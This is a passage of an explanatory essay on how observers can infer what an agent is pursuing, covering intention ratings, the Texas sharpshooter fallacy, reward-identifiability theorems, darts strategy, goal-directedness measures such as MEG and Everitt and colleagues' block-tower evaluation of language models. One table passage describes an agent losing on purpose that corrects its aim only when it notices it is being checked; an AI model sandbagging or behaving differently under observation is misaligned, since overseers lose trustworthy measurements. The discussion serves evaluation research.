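Across the twelve combinations of conditions in the three studies, average ratings of intention correlated at 0.98 with ratings of causation, compared with 0.82 for know-how and 0.88 for probability. But averages hide disagreement between individuals, and Quillien acknowledges that most of his evidence is correlational. His exploratory estimates are that causal judgements account for 45% to 64% of the effects he was trying to explain. All the participants lived in the United States.

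These experiments concern whether someone *brought about* an outcome intentionally, which differs from whether he was *pursuing* it. Each agent's goal is clear in the stories. Mike has the bull in his sights before his hand slips, so he is aiming at it just as Jake is. The gumball machine's mistake lowers Liz's intentionality ratings, even though it happens after she presses the button and so can't affect what she was trying to get. If people refuse to call a lucky success intentional, that is therefore no evidence that the agent was pursuing something else. Mike's hit, like the single bull by Kenny's darts player, isn't much evidence of ability either.

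### Ten misses around the bull

Misses can be better evidence of aim than a hit. Suppose a man fires ten shots at a board one metre square, with a bullseye one centimetre across at its centre. All ten miss the bullseye but land within 10 cm of its centre.

A circle with a radius of 10 cm has an area of about 314 cm², and the board has an area of 10,000 cm². A shot that is equally likely to land anywhere on the board therefore has a chance of 0.0314 of landing in the circle. If the shots are independent, the chance that all ten do so is

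0.0314¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁵,

or one in a thousand million million. The misses hardly count against the idea that he was aiming at the bull. If his shots scatter evenly over the circle, each has a chance of only 1 in 400 of hitting something so small, and he would miss with all ten about 97.5% of the time.

The calculation rules out that he was firing at random over the whole board. But somebody could have clamped the rifle in a vice pointing at the middle, or he could have been aiming at a fly beside the bullseye. An observer still has to find out why the shots landed near the middle.

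The figure also holds only if someone chose the centre of the circle before the shots. In the *Texas sharpshooter fallacy*, a man fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Because he picks the circle to contain them, the chance that they lie inside it is 1, however he was shooting. With enough bullets, he can do this even if he fires at random. After 300 random shots at the board, an average circle of this size contains more than nine holes, so he should have no trouble finding one with ten. He can then fill in the other 290 holes and paint a bull in the middle of that circle.

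If the man fired only ten shots, such a tight cluster is surprising even if nobody marked a centre in advance. Ten holes can fit into a circle with a radius of 10 cm only if the last nine are all within 20 cm of the first. The chance of that is at most 0.126⁹, or about eight in a billion. The observer can conclude that something concentrated the shots, but she can't work out what it was from a bullseye painted in the middle of them. To find out, she needs to name a candidate before ten new shots are fired.

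People who study a log after the fact are in the same position as the painter. The robot's twenty failed trips ended at the lift or in it, so anyone who reads the log can claim that the lift was its target all along. The same reasoning would imply that rain is trying to reach the sea. The engineers have a better reason to suspect that the lift was the target, and could have named it before the trips began, because they know that the robot nearly always earned a point soon after getting there.

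### Two aims that predict the same holes

Suppose now that the ten holes cluster around a point 4 cm to the left of the bull. Perhaps the rifle has an accurate sight and the man is aiming 4 cm to the left. Or perhaps he is aiming at the bull with a faulty sight that sends every shot 4 cm to the left. Call these explanations L and B, and let D stand for the holes. By Bayes' rule,

P(L | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | L) / P(D | B)] × [P(L) / P(B)].

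If his shots scatter equally widely under L and B, then both give the holes the same probability, so the fraction in square brackets is 1 and the shots don't change the odds. Somebody who thought a faulty sight nine times as likely as an aim to the left should still think so. A thousand more shots would make the estimate of the 4 cm more precise, but they wouldn't change those odds either.

To learn more, the observer has to change something. She could move the bull, replace the sight with an accurate one without telling the man, or show him where his shots are landing. The table gives the likely result of each change under four explanations, including two that differ from L only in why he aims to the left.

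| What he is doing | She moves the bull 30 cm to the right | She fits an accurate sight | She shows him the holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming at the bull with a faulty sight | The holes follow it | The holes move onto the bull | He corrects his aim |
| Aiming at a knot in the wood, 4 cm to the left | The holes stay by the knot | Nothing changes | He carries on |
| Aiming 4 cm to the left of the bull in order to lose narrowly | The holes follow it | Nothing changes | He carries on |
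| Aiming 4 cm to the left because he wrongly thinks that the sight throws shots to the right | The holes follow it | Nothing changes | He corrects his aim |

No single change separates all four. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, which is equivalent to moving the bull, and this showed that the agent wasn't reliably tracking the coin. Moving the bull would not be enough here, because the man who wants to lose narrowly tracks it as closely as anyone. He differs from the man who is mistaken about his sight only in what he does when he learns where his shots have gone. Even that test can mislead, because a man who is losing on purpose may correct his aim only because he has noticed that somebody is checking.

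### A marksman who fails to miss

Each row of the table combines something the man wants with a way of acting on it, and assumes that he acts fairly sensibly. Without that assumption, no number of changes to the range would show what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, errors and biases. An observer sees at most the policy π, so any pair for which

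p(R) = π

fits everything she could see. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that makes the pair fit. The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

Another pair is more troubling because it looks less like a trick. Define −p as the planner that treats each reward as if it were the opposite reward, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

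(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

A man who wants to hit the bullseye and is good at getting what he wants may behave just like a man who wants to miss it and always does the opposite of what would help. The second man keeps hitting the bullseye although he wants to miss. When an observer moves the bullseye, he follows it, and when she shows him that he has drifted to the left, he corrects his aim and hits it again.

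This problem is more serious than the uncertainty about the sight. The man with the faulty sight and the man aiming at the knot have different policies, so the observer could tell them apart by trying the right circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if she already knew what the agent would do in every circumstance, its goal would still be open.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider whether a preference for simple explanations would rule out the far-fetched story of the man who fails to miss. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. In any reasonable programming language, swapping p and R for their opposites barely changes this length, so the preference gives little reason to reject that story. Some of the simplest pairs are useless, such as a man who wants nothing and just has this policy, or one whose only wish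 is to make exactly the movements he makes. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases has to include many details about how the person goes wrong, so it is likely to be longer, and a preference for simplicity would then favour the wrong explanations.

They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what agents tend to want or what counts as acting reasonably, and that she cannot derive these from observation alone. People evidently have such assumptions, because they often agree about what somebody else is trying to do and how he is failing. So the theorem gives an observer at a real rifle range no reason to seriously consider that a man is trying to miss and failing. The theorem matters for learned agents because people may apply the same assumptions to a system that goes wrong in ways no person would.

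Looking inside an agent may help identify its goal. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been playing as though he does. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and the better hand wins. She may want to win his money and think he probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he does have them. Her call is consistent with either of these opposite goals, depending on what she believes about his hand.

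Armstrong and Mindermann write out two short programs that Alice might be following. One calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who could read Alice's program would know what she wanted, provided that the quantity labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance. Quantities in a human brain or a neural network have no such labels. If Alice were a real person, we would normally watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but this assumes that she would then play sensibly for whatever she wants.

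### Aiming away from the best score

An observer may know exactly where someone is aiming without knowing his goal. The highest-scoring spot on a dartboard is the treble 20, a small strip worth 60 points. Tibshirani, Price and Taylor write in *A Statistician Plays Darts* that most players aim for it regardless of their skill, although it isn't always the best choice.

The numbers on either side of the 20 are 1 and 5, while those beside the 19 are 3 and 7. Suppose a player hits the treble he aims at with probability a, the ordinary part of the same number with probability b, and the ordinary part of one of the two neighbouring numbers, equally often, with probability c. His average scores are then

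aiming at treble 20: 60a + 20b + 3c

aiming at treble 19: 57a + 19b + 5c.

The treble 19 is better if 2c is greater than 3a + b. With a = 0.1, b = 0.4 and c = 0.5, for example, he averages 15.5 points a dart by aiming at the treble 20 and 15.8 by aiming at the treble 19.

Real darts can also stray up and down. According to The Conversation's summary of Ryan Tibshirani's advice, players accurate to within 5 mm should aim at the treble 20, those accurate to within 25 mm at the treble 19, and those accurate only to 60 mm somewhat below and to the left of the centre of the board. A poor player who aims at the treble 20 averages 10.2 points, less than the 12.8 he would get by throwing at random.

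The best point to aim at can change abruptly as a player gets worse. Matthew Aitkenhead, a soil scientist, had earlier pinned paper to a board and measured where darts landed. He told The Register (2007) that the best point first moves slightly upwards from the treble 20, then jumps a long way to the treble 19, and then curves round towards the bull. So two players who differ only slightly in skill may aim at nearly opposite sides of the board while pursuing the same goal. An observer who assumed that each player's goal was to hit the point they aimed at would wrongly conclude that one of them preferred 57 points to 60.

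Professional players also aim at odd-looking places. In a 2018 match, Peter Wright needed 18 points to win a leg, a single game within the match. A player has to finish on exactly zero with a double, so the obvious choice was the double nine. Imperial College London reports that he aimed at the single two instead and hit it. He then needed the double eight with one of his two remaining darts, and missed with both. Still, the choice had an advantage. A dart that just misses the double nine and lands in the single nine leaves 9 points, which no double can finish. A dart that just misses the double eight and lands in the single eight leaves 8, so he can try for the double four. Whether this advantage justified using a dart depends on how good Wright was at each double.

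To judge such choices, researchers fit a model of each player's skill at each part of the board, but they have little data on the targets players avoid. *An Empirical Bayes Approach for Estimating Skill Models for Professional Darts Players* (2023) covers 16 professionals. Together they aimed only 232 darts, less than 0.15% of their throws, at the doubles 11, 13, 15 and 17, so the researchers had to fill the gaps with statistical estimates. A player may avoid a double because he is bad at it, which leaves little direct evidence of how bad he is.

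The delivery robot could look equally odd while doing the right thing. Suppose the lift is far more likely to go to the sixth floor because someone there calls it than because the robot presses the top button. The robot may then have the best chance of reaching the sixth floor with its parcel if it drives into the lift, presses nothing and waits. Its log would look the same as that of a robot whose only goal is to get into the lift.

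### A shot too long to aim

In all these cases, aiming somewhere makes a shot more likely to land there. In his post *the clueless sniper and the principle of indifference*, Jim Buhler asks whether this holds at any distance. In his example, a sniper sees a terrorist standing near a child, farther away than anyone has ever hit a target. The sniper's superior admits that wind and other factors will push the bullet off course, but argues that if the sniper aims at the terrorist, he is still at least slightly more likely to hit him than the child. Buhler asks whether the superior is right, leaving aside whether anyone should take the shot.

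Several readers thought so, because many small, independent disturbances tend to produce a bell-shaped scatter that peaks at the point aimed at. One compared it to blurring a picture of a bright spot, which leaves the middle brightest. The sniper will almost certainly miss that exact point, but no other single point is more likely to be hit.

Suppose, to put figures on this, that the shots scatter with a standard deviation of 20 metres in each direction, and that the child is one metre from the man and presents a target of the same size. The man is then more likely to be hit by a factor of

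exp(1² / (2 × 20²)) ≈ 1.00125.

If each presents half a square metre, the chance of hitting either one is about 1 in 5,000, and the two chances differ by about 1 in 4 million.

The advantage disappears if the bullets drift half a metre towards the child, and reverses if they drift any farther. Buhler points out that some influences are systematic. The Earth's rotation may push the bullet to the right while a visible wind pushes it to the left, and the sniper cannot tell which effect is larger. Buhler finds it suspiciously convenient to suppose that they balance out exactly where the sniper is aiming.

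Buhler relies here on a distinction Greaves draws in *Cluelessness* (2016) between simple and complex cases of not knowing what an action will lead to. Greaves thinks the simple cases pose no problem, because one may treat the unknown possibilities as equally likely in either direction. In the complex cases, as Buhler understands them, there are systematic reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. He thinks the sniper is in that position and so has no grounds for any view about whom he is more likely to hit.

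The superior appeals to the *principle of indifference*, under which someone without relevant evidence should treat all the possibilities as equally likely. One reader noticed that this doesn't support him, because the principle would make the bullet equally likely to land anywhere near the man, including on the child. The superior needs the separate claim that errors tend to cancel. Another reader imagined a sniper so ignorant that he knows only that he will either hit or miss. Under the principle, he should give himself a 50% chance of hitting, which is far better than any trained sniper would expect, even though his ignorance hasn't improved his shooting.

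The disagreement is about what the sniper should believe about the drift. If he thinks that small drifts are more likely than large ones, and that drifts to the left and right are equally likely, his best guess is still that the bullet will land where he aims. If he can't form any such belief, he has no reason to think that aiming at the man makes him more likely to hit the man than the child. He could learn more about the drift by first firing at a rock at the same distance, as one reader suggested, but the shots might warn his target.

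The marksman's beliefs also affect what an observer can learn from where he aims. He still has some influence over the outcome by firing, because he will certainly hit nobody if he never fires. But if he thinks that shifting his aim by a metre makes no difference to whom he hits, then trying to hit the man gives him no reason to aim at the man rather than the child, and an observer cannot tell from his aim which of them he wants to hit. If he agrees with his superior, a metre's difference in his aim is good evidence of whom he is trying to shoot, even though neither of them expects the bullet to hit anyone.

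## Goals as the best prediction of behaviour

An observer who knows whom a sniper wants to hit can often predict where he will point his rifle, even if she is sure he will miss. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that an agent pursues a target if assuming that goal predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. An agent that has never succeeded can pass this test, because the test concerns what it does rather than what it achieves. However, under the most developed measure of this kind, an agent with no chance of success scores zero, while an agent with a one in a million chance can score as high as one that usually succeeds.

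### Stones, thermostats and Go programs

This view comes from Dennett's intentional stance. Anyone can treat anything as an agent with beliefs and desires, so the interesting question is when doing so predicts its behaviour better than physics does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Their game-playing example is the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short.

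Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. A *device* description states which output follows each input, and an *agent* description states what the system is maximising. If the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the average for the device descriptions. In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. There is one agent description for each balloon, and each allows for mistakes. The device descriptions include every rule that picks the next move from the last move and the kind of square ahead, such as a rule for following walls. There are over a hundred million million of these.

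The calculation uses the triangle's moves, so a triangle that heads for the red balloon but never reaches it can still count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends partly on what the observer already knows and how efficiently she can apply each stance.

### A strong player that always loses

People who adopt the intentional stance often predict that the agent will reach its goal. Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, objects that this confuses having a goal with being good at reaching it. AlphaGo beats almost everyone, so predicting that it will win is normally right. Against AlphaZero, a stronger program, it will lose repeatedly. But it will still be trying to win, and someone who assumes this can still predict many of its moves.

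Judging explanations of behaviour by how well they fit the results can give absurd answers. The essay *Goal-directedness* describes a wasp caught in a trap baited with sugar water. "It wants to be in the trap" fits the result better than "it wants sugar". By the same reasoning, a chess player who usually loses may seem to be trying to lose.

The essay's remedy is to include the agent's limitations in the explanation. A weak chess program may look only a few moves ahead and judge positions by counting pieces. It may also treat its two knights as different pieces, and fail to recognise a winning position from its own database because the wrong knight is on the board. An animal that cannot tell sweet berries from poisonous ones will sensibly avoid both. If a sweet berry is worth 2 to it and a poisonous one −100, avoiding them all is best once about one in fifty is poisonous. An observer who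 didn't know about this limitation might conclude that the animal doesn't want sweet berries. Each added limitation makes the explanation more complex, so it should be included only if it improves the predictions enough to justify the added complexity.

Shimi wanted to measure how hard a system is trying, regardless of how well it does. The target is a set of states G, with a reward of 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere. A system's *focus* on G is higher the closer its policy is to one that reinforcement learning could produce from this reward, including the poor policies from early in training. For deterministic policies, the distance can be the number of states in which two policies choose different actions. A beginner that has trained to win at Go therefore has full focus on winning, even if it loses to nearly everyone.

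The difficulty is deciding how much training is enough. Training has to start from some policy, so if no training were enough, every policy would have full focus on every target. Shimi suggested requiring that training has updated the value of every state at least once. A reader replied that a program that had visited every position in Go would be extremely good at it, so this condition would make focus depend on competence again. Shimi dropped the condition and had no replacement.

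Trivial targets are also a problem. If G contains every state, every policy earns the maximum reward, so every policy has full focus on G. More generally, Shimi accepts that enlarging a target never reduces the focus on it. A system that only ever fetches bananas would therefore count as fully focused on "fetch bananas or beat me at chess". Shimi proposes giving less weight to large targets. A reader suggested measuring focus in many environments and taking the lowest value. The banana fetcher would then also be tested in a room that has no bananas but has a chessboard on which it could checkmate in one move.

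The same reader pointed out that a policy can trivially have full focus when training never reaches the target. If the delivery robot's lift shaft stops at the fifth floor, the robot never receives a reward for reaching the sixth, so training has nothing to reinforce. Focus then cannot distinguish a robot that keeps reaching for the top button from one that stays in the lobby.

### The gain over guessing

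MacDermott and colleagues calculate what an agent pursuing a target would do, instead of training one. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. Suppose a mouse faces two doors and can smell which one has cheese behind it.

The calculation starts with a causal model of three variables. S is the position of the cheese, D is the door the mouse takes, and T is whether it gets the cheese. S affects D and T, and D affects T. The observer then adds a utility U to represent a hypothesis about what the mouse wants. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

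Next she needs to know how a mouse with this utility would behave. Assuming that it always takes the right door would exclude every mouse that makes mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider each average utility that some policy achieves, and choose the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. *Entropy* is the measure of randomness. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does. For a single decision, these policies all have the form

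π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

where the sum is over all the options d′. The number β represents how strongly the mouse's choices depend on utility. At β = 0 it picks a door at random, and as β grows it takes the better door more and more reliably. A negative β describes a mouse that tends to take the worse door.

Finally, she chooses the β that best predicts the real mouse and works out how much better it does than guessing:

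MEG = max over β of E_π[ ln π_β(D | S) − ln(1/n) ].

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, and n is the number of options. If the mouse takes the door with the cheese 90% of the time, the best β is ln 3, because π_β then also gives that door a probability of 0.9. The gain is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.9 ln(1.8) + 0.1 ln(0.2) ≈ 0.37 nats.

The score is measured in *nats*, the unit of information for natural logarithms. A mouse that always takes the correct door scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for two doors, and one that chooses at random scores 0. The score can be read as evidence that the mouse wants cheese. If it chooses correctly nine times out of ten, that sequence of choices is about 40 times as probable under the hypothesis that it wants cheese as under the hypothesis that it is guessing.

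A prediction that the mouse will succeed every time gives any mistake a probability of 0, so it would fail completely the first time the mouse made one. Allowing for different values of β avoids this, but the score still depends partly on competence. A mouse that is right 80% of the time scores only 0.19, because its behaviour is harder to distinguish from guessing. A mouse that takes the door with the cheese only 10% of the time scores 0.37, the same as the first mouse, because avoiding cheese that reliably is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such scores a minus sign.

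An agent's score also depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in Cliff World, a small grid where wind pushes the agent towards a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 nats over its many decisions. When the agent moved at random one time in ten, its score for the same reward fell to 2.4. This is probably because the policies π_β make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas an agent that errs at random is as likely to step off the cliff as to take a harmless detour. When the researchers used a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted that agent, the score was 26.1. A low score for one supposed goal can therefore mean that the agent's mistakes don't follow the pattern the model assumes.

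Easier tasks also gave lower scores, because doing well at something easy is weaker evidence of trying. When the goal region grew from one square to four, the best policy's score for reaching it halved to 18.9.

One of their theorems is useful when nobody has seen an agent reach its target. If a decision affects the target only through some intermediate variables, the agent scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. The robot's choice of button, for instance, affects a delivery only through where the lift goes, so a robot that scores well for delivering parcels to the right floor must also score well for sending the lift there. The intermediate variables have to include the address on the parcel, or a robot that follows instructions would seem to change its goal with every trip. A high score for the lift doesn't imply a high score for delivery, because a robot that simply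 likes to ride to the floor on the label would score just as well for the lift.

### A door that never opens

Suppose now that the door with the cheese opens on only one attempt in a hundred. The mouse still chooses it 90% of the time. That door now has an average utility of −0.98, compared with −1 for the other, so a mouse would need to be very sensitive to small differences in utility to choose so consistently between them. The best β rises from ln 3 to 100 ln 3, or about 110, but the predictions don't change, so the score is still 0.37.

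The same would be true if the door opened one time in a million. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their definition. Making success rarer has the same effect as multiplying the utility by a small number, and they prove that the score doesn't depend on the scale of the utility. If the door never opens, however, both doors are worth −1, so no value of β favours either and the score drops to 0.

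MacDermott and colleagues prove a general version of this last result, that the gain is 0 whenever an agent's decisions have no effect on the utility. In that case, every policy gives the same average utility. The comparison includes only the most random policy that achieves this average, which is to choose at random, and that policy's predictions are exactly as good as guessing.

The proof does not depend on how the mouse behaves. Even if the mouse threw itself at the door beside the cheese a thousand times, it would still score 0, because the score here depends only on the door. MacDermott and colleagues present the result, that a system cannot be goal-directed towards a utility it cannot affect, as a condition that a good measure should satisfy. The zero is therefore an assumption about what goal-directedness is, and they prove that their formula respects it.

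The argument from equally good policies gives the assumption some support, but only if the agent itself believes its actions make no difference. MEG uses the observer's model of the world, in which the door is permanently stuck. If one instead used the mouse's model, and the mouse expected the door to open one time in a hundred, its score would be 0.37 even if the door were nailed shut. Arghal and colleagues likewise propose judging an agent's behaviour relative to its beliefs and not only to the facts. The observer then needs a way to find out what the agent believes.

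The zero also depends on how much of the world the model covers. If a hundred doors look alike to the mouse and only one opens, the mouse scores 0.37 in a model of all hundred but 0 in a model of only the nailed door in front of it. A robot pressing a lift button whose wire is cut scores 0 in a model of today's lift but may score highly in a model of lifts in general.

### Would it have acted differently?

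MEG is calculated from behaviour in the situations the agent actually meets, and MacDermott and colleagues accept that an accidental goal may predict behaviour there as well as the real one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) includes other situations in its definition of an agent, which is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

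Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

while going left gets it only 30% of the time. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse knows this, a mouse that wants cheese will go left. She can also leave the cheese alone and change the ice, so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. It should then set off to the left, *away* from where the cheese usually is, in order to slide towards it. A mouse with a habit of going right, or one that simply walks towards the smell of cheese, would not do this.

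The experimenter can make further changes to distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If she makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up, and the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, then it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. She can also make the mouse's position independent of the direction it sets off in. If the mouse still changes direction when she moves the cheese, it isn't doing so to achieve anything.

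These comparisons are between what the mouse does in different conditions, so it need not get cheese in any of them. The engineers could test the robot in a similar way by rewiring the lift so that the third button leads to the sixth floor, without changing the labels. They then send the robot a notice about the change and give it a parcel for the sixth floor. A robot that only matches the number on the parcel to the number on the button will press the button labelled 6, and one that wants only to be in the lift has no reason to act on the notice. If the robot presses the third button, and follows the new notice each time the engineers rewire the lift, that is good evidence that it is trying to reach the sixth floor, even if somebody calls the lift away on every trip before it gets there.

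However, the robot has to know about the changes. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a mouse could learn about them by going through the same situation many times. This won't work for a target that the agent never reaches if the only feedback is whether it got there, because the feedback would be the same in every version of the situation. The agent needs another source of information, such as a notice, a map or experience on lower floors. A robot that cannot understand the notice may fail the test even though it is trying to reach the sixth floor.

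An agent that cannot influence its target can also pass the test, provided the experimenter can make a change that would give it influence and the agent can find out about that change. A robot at a lift with a cut wire can pass because the engineers can repair the wire. The mathematicians who looked for a proof that doesn't exist are harder to test because no experimenter can make one exist.

For learned agents, it matters whether the test applies to the agent or to the process that made it. If somebody replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, but the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, but that the thermostat alone is not. They say the same of most reinforcement learning policies, which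 stop changing when training ends. The example robot's policy would be an exception, because it takes account of notices about the lift.

Including the training process makes the test easier to pass, but it can lead us to attribute the wrong goal to the trained policy. In CoinRun, training with the coins moved produced a different policy, but the policy trained on the original levels ran straight past the moved coins. To find out what that policy is pursuing, one has to change its environment without retraining it.

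Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram of a system, including which variables are decisions and which are utilities, under fairly strong assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best policy for their situation. Another is that each agent's decisions affect its own utility. They give a case where this second assumption fails, which resembles two neighbours deciding whether to water each other's gardens. Watering the other's garden does nothing for one's own, but a known policy of watering only for people who return the favour might. The procedure wrongly classifies such a decision as a chance event. The result also depends on which variables the observer includes. If she leaves out the real utility but includes something that affects it, such as a robot's position, the procedure will label that as the utility.

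### Whether measurement can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their first premise is that a measure must distinguish having a goal from being able to achieve it. Besides the mouse without cheese and the mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, they imagine a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, so its best behaviour is the same as random behaviour. They add that MEG gives a mouse in a grid without cheese a score of 0, which is also the highest score any mouse could get there, so all mice count as equally goal-directed towards the cheese.

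This is correct, and it is a good reason not to read the zero as evidence of indifference. Rajcic and Søgaard are unsure whether MEG also gives 0 to the mouse with the black hole, since its choices do affect its route. It does if only the final outcome matters, because the proof requires only that every policy has the same average utility. But the objection applies to measures based on the actual effects of an agent's actions. It is much weaker against a measure based on the agent's beliefs, or against Kenton and colleagues' test, which depends on what the agent would do if it had some influence. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest first measuring what an agent can do, then comparing its behaviour with the best those abilities allow, as some tests on language models do.

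They next argue that goals have no definite level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. One can always add another condition to the description of a goal and ask whether the mouse wants that too. A defender can answer that many of these differences are testable. If the experimenter swaps the cheese for another kind and the mouse turns away, it did not want just any cheese. Arghal and colleagues cite a result by Amin and Singh (2016) that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer can design the environments and the agent always does what is best for its goal. Real agents don't always do what is best for their goals. Even so, most uses of a goal attribution don't require every detail. An engineer who wants to know whether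 the robot will try for the sixth floor doesn't need to know whether it would also accept the roof.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that causal influence diagrams describe one agent in a world without other agents. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects from it. The calculations quickly become too large to carry out. But a question can be too hard to calculate and still have a correct answer, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge. In many cases, an observer can also hold the second mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the first mouse's surroundings, though this gives the wrong answer if the first mouse is trying to change how the second behaves.

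Rajcic and Søgaard think a researcher could not avoid these problems by finding the goal inside the system, because different internal workings can produce the same pursuit and a goal may depend partly on the surroundings. A mouse might represent only "something yellow" when it is looking for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

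The experiment is weak evidence for such a general claim. The classifiers received the raw weights, which can differ greatly between networks that compute the same thing. If the networks were linear throughout, multiplying each network's layers together would give its boundary between the two categories, and this should reveal the task whenever the boundaries for the two tasks differ. The failure may show only that the task is hard to identify from raw weights.

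Their last premise comes from Dennett. If predicting well is enough to make an interpretation right, then two different interpretations can both be right, so a measurement depends on the framework the observer chose. Defenders can accept this without conceding much. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but two people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. Likewise, observers who agree on the variables, the causal model and the possible goals will get the same 0.37 nats for the mouse. They can also test rival frameworks by checking which predicts better when the world changes. If two frameworks predict equally well under every change anyone can make, Dennett would have no reason to choose between them, although someone who thinks goals are real internal states would.

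Rajcic and Søgaard allow that such measures may be useful in suitable settings, but they would rather observe agents in realistic simulations, looking for features such as persistence without trying to define the agents' goals. Observers probably couldn't avoid defining goals for long, because a system persists *with respect to* some outcome. Anyone studying the robot's persistence has to decide whether to look for persistence in reaching the sixth floor or in reaching the lift.

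## Telling inability from lack of pursuit in language model agents

Suppose a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks on a table, and it picks the wrong two. It may be unable to work out which blocks are tallest, it may have a false belief about their heights because of a measurement error, or it may have been able to find out but not tried. The tower is the same in all three cases, but only the third gives us a reason to doubt that the model was pursuing the tallest tower.

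### What the model could have built

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) gave models this task and similar ones in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", so they had to measure each model's capabilities separately.

The models typed commands to act on a simulated table with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. One command measured a block's height, with a typical error of a tenth of that height. The models could measure a block any number of times and were told in their instructions that repeated measurements help. Averaging four measurements halves the typical error.

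In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers recorded its errors. They then simulated what it would build if it measured just as well during the larger task. The simulation adds one of the recorded errors to the true height of each block, picks the two blocks that now seem tallest, and notes how tall they really are together. Everitt and colleagues ran this 10,000 times for each task and setting, and compared the average with the model's actual towers:

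GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀]).

R is the score, here the height of the tower. π is the model's actual policy, π₀ picks at random, and the maximum is over policies π* with the model's level of skill. The simulation estimates that maximum.

With three blocks, for example, two picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make 16.25 cm. Suppose the simulation predicts 16 cm for one model, but the model's towers average 15.6 cm. Its goal-directedness is (15.6 − 15)/(16 − 15) = 0.6. A model that is worse at measuring, with a predicted height of 15.6 cm, would score 1 if its towers also averaged 15.6 cm, because it would have done as well as its skills allowed.

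In three further tasks, the models had to divide all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one task they only named the best division, in another they also built it, and in the third they had to measure the blocks before doing both. During building, the program replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes interrupted the models with a passage from Wikipedia.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, so their results may not hold for later models. Most models scored below 1, especially on tasks that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights to build a tower than when its whole task was to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably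 measure again, then built a poor tower without doing so. In another, it measured the two most promising blocks four times each and built the best tower possible.

Scores depended on more than success. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a tower specified for them, but no better than other models when they also had to choose which tower to build, so they got lower scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something fairly stable about them.

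### Combining skills may itself be a skill

A model that can do each part of a task may still be unable to combine the parts. Everitt and colleagues recognise that a shortfall would then reflect poor planning rather than a lack of goal-directedness. They read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, such as measuring before stacking. In the tasks with two towers, however, they had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model came up with might not be the best.

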